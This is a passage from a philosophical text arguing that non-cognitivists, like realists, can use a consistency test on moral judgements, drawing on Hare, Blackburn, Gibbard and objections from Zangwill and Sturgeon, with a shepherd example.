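Anti-realists can use the consistency test too. *Non-cognitivists*, for example, hold that moral judgements express states like desires or plans, not beliefs about moral facts, and they have explained ascriptive supervenience in several ways. R. M. Hare held that people moralise partly to teach others their standards, which they can do only if the learners can recognise a pattern. Simon Blackburn explains it by saying that moral attitudes are supposed to guide decisions. Allan Gibbard appeals to a requirement that plans be consistent.

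Critics, including Zangwill and Sturgeon, reply that the usefulness of consistency doesn't show that moral concepts require it. They add that teaching and deciding seem to require consistency only across worlds much like ours, whereas supervenience covers every possible world. This second objection barely weakens the consistency test, because the old and new descriptions describe the same situation in the same world.

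The test also doesn't require moral judgements to be true or false. Only the first of the four ways to describe the teacher's mistake mentions a false moral judgement. A non-cognitivist could say instead that she was misusing moral words or being unfair.

So a shepherd who believes that "bad" only expresses her attitudes can still notice that a lamb's distress upsets her, but that she is indifferent when she reads about the same lamb's condition in a blood test. She has as much reason as a realist to give up the zero translation, and she is left with the same four translations, though she may not believe that one of them was correct before she chose it.
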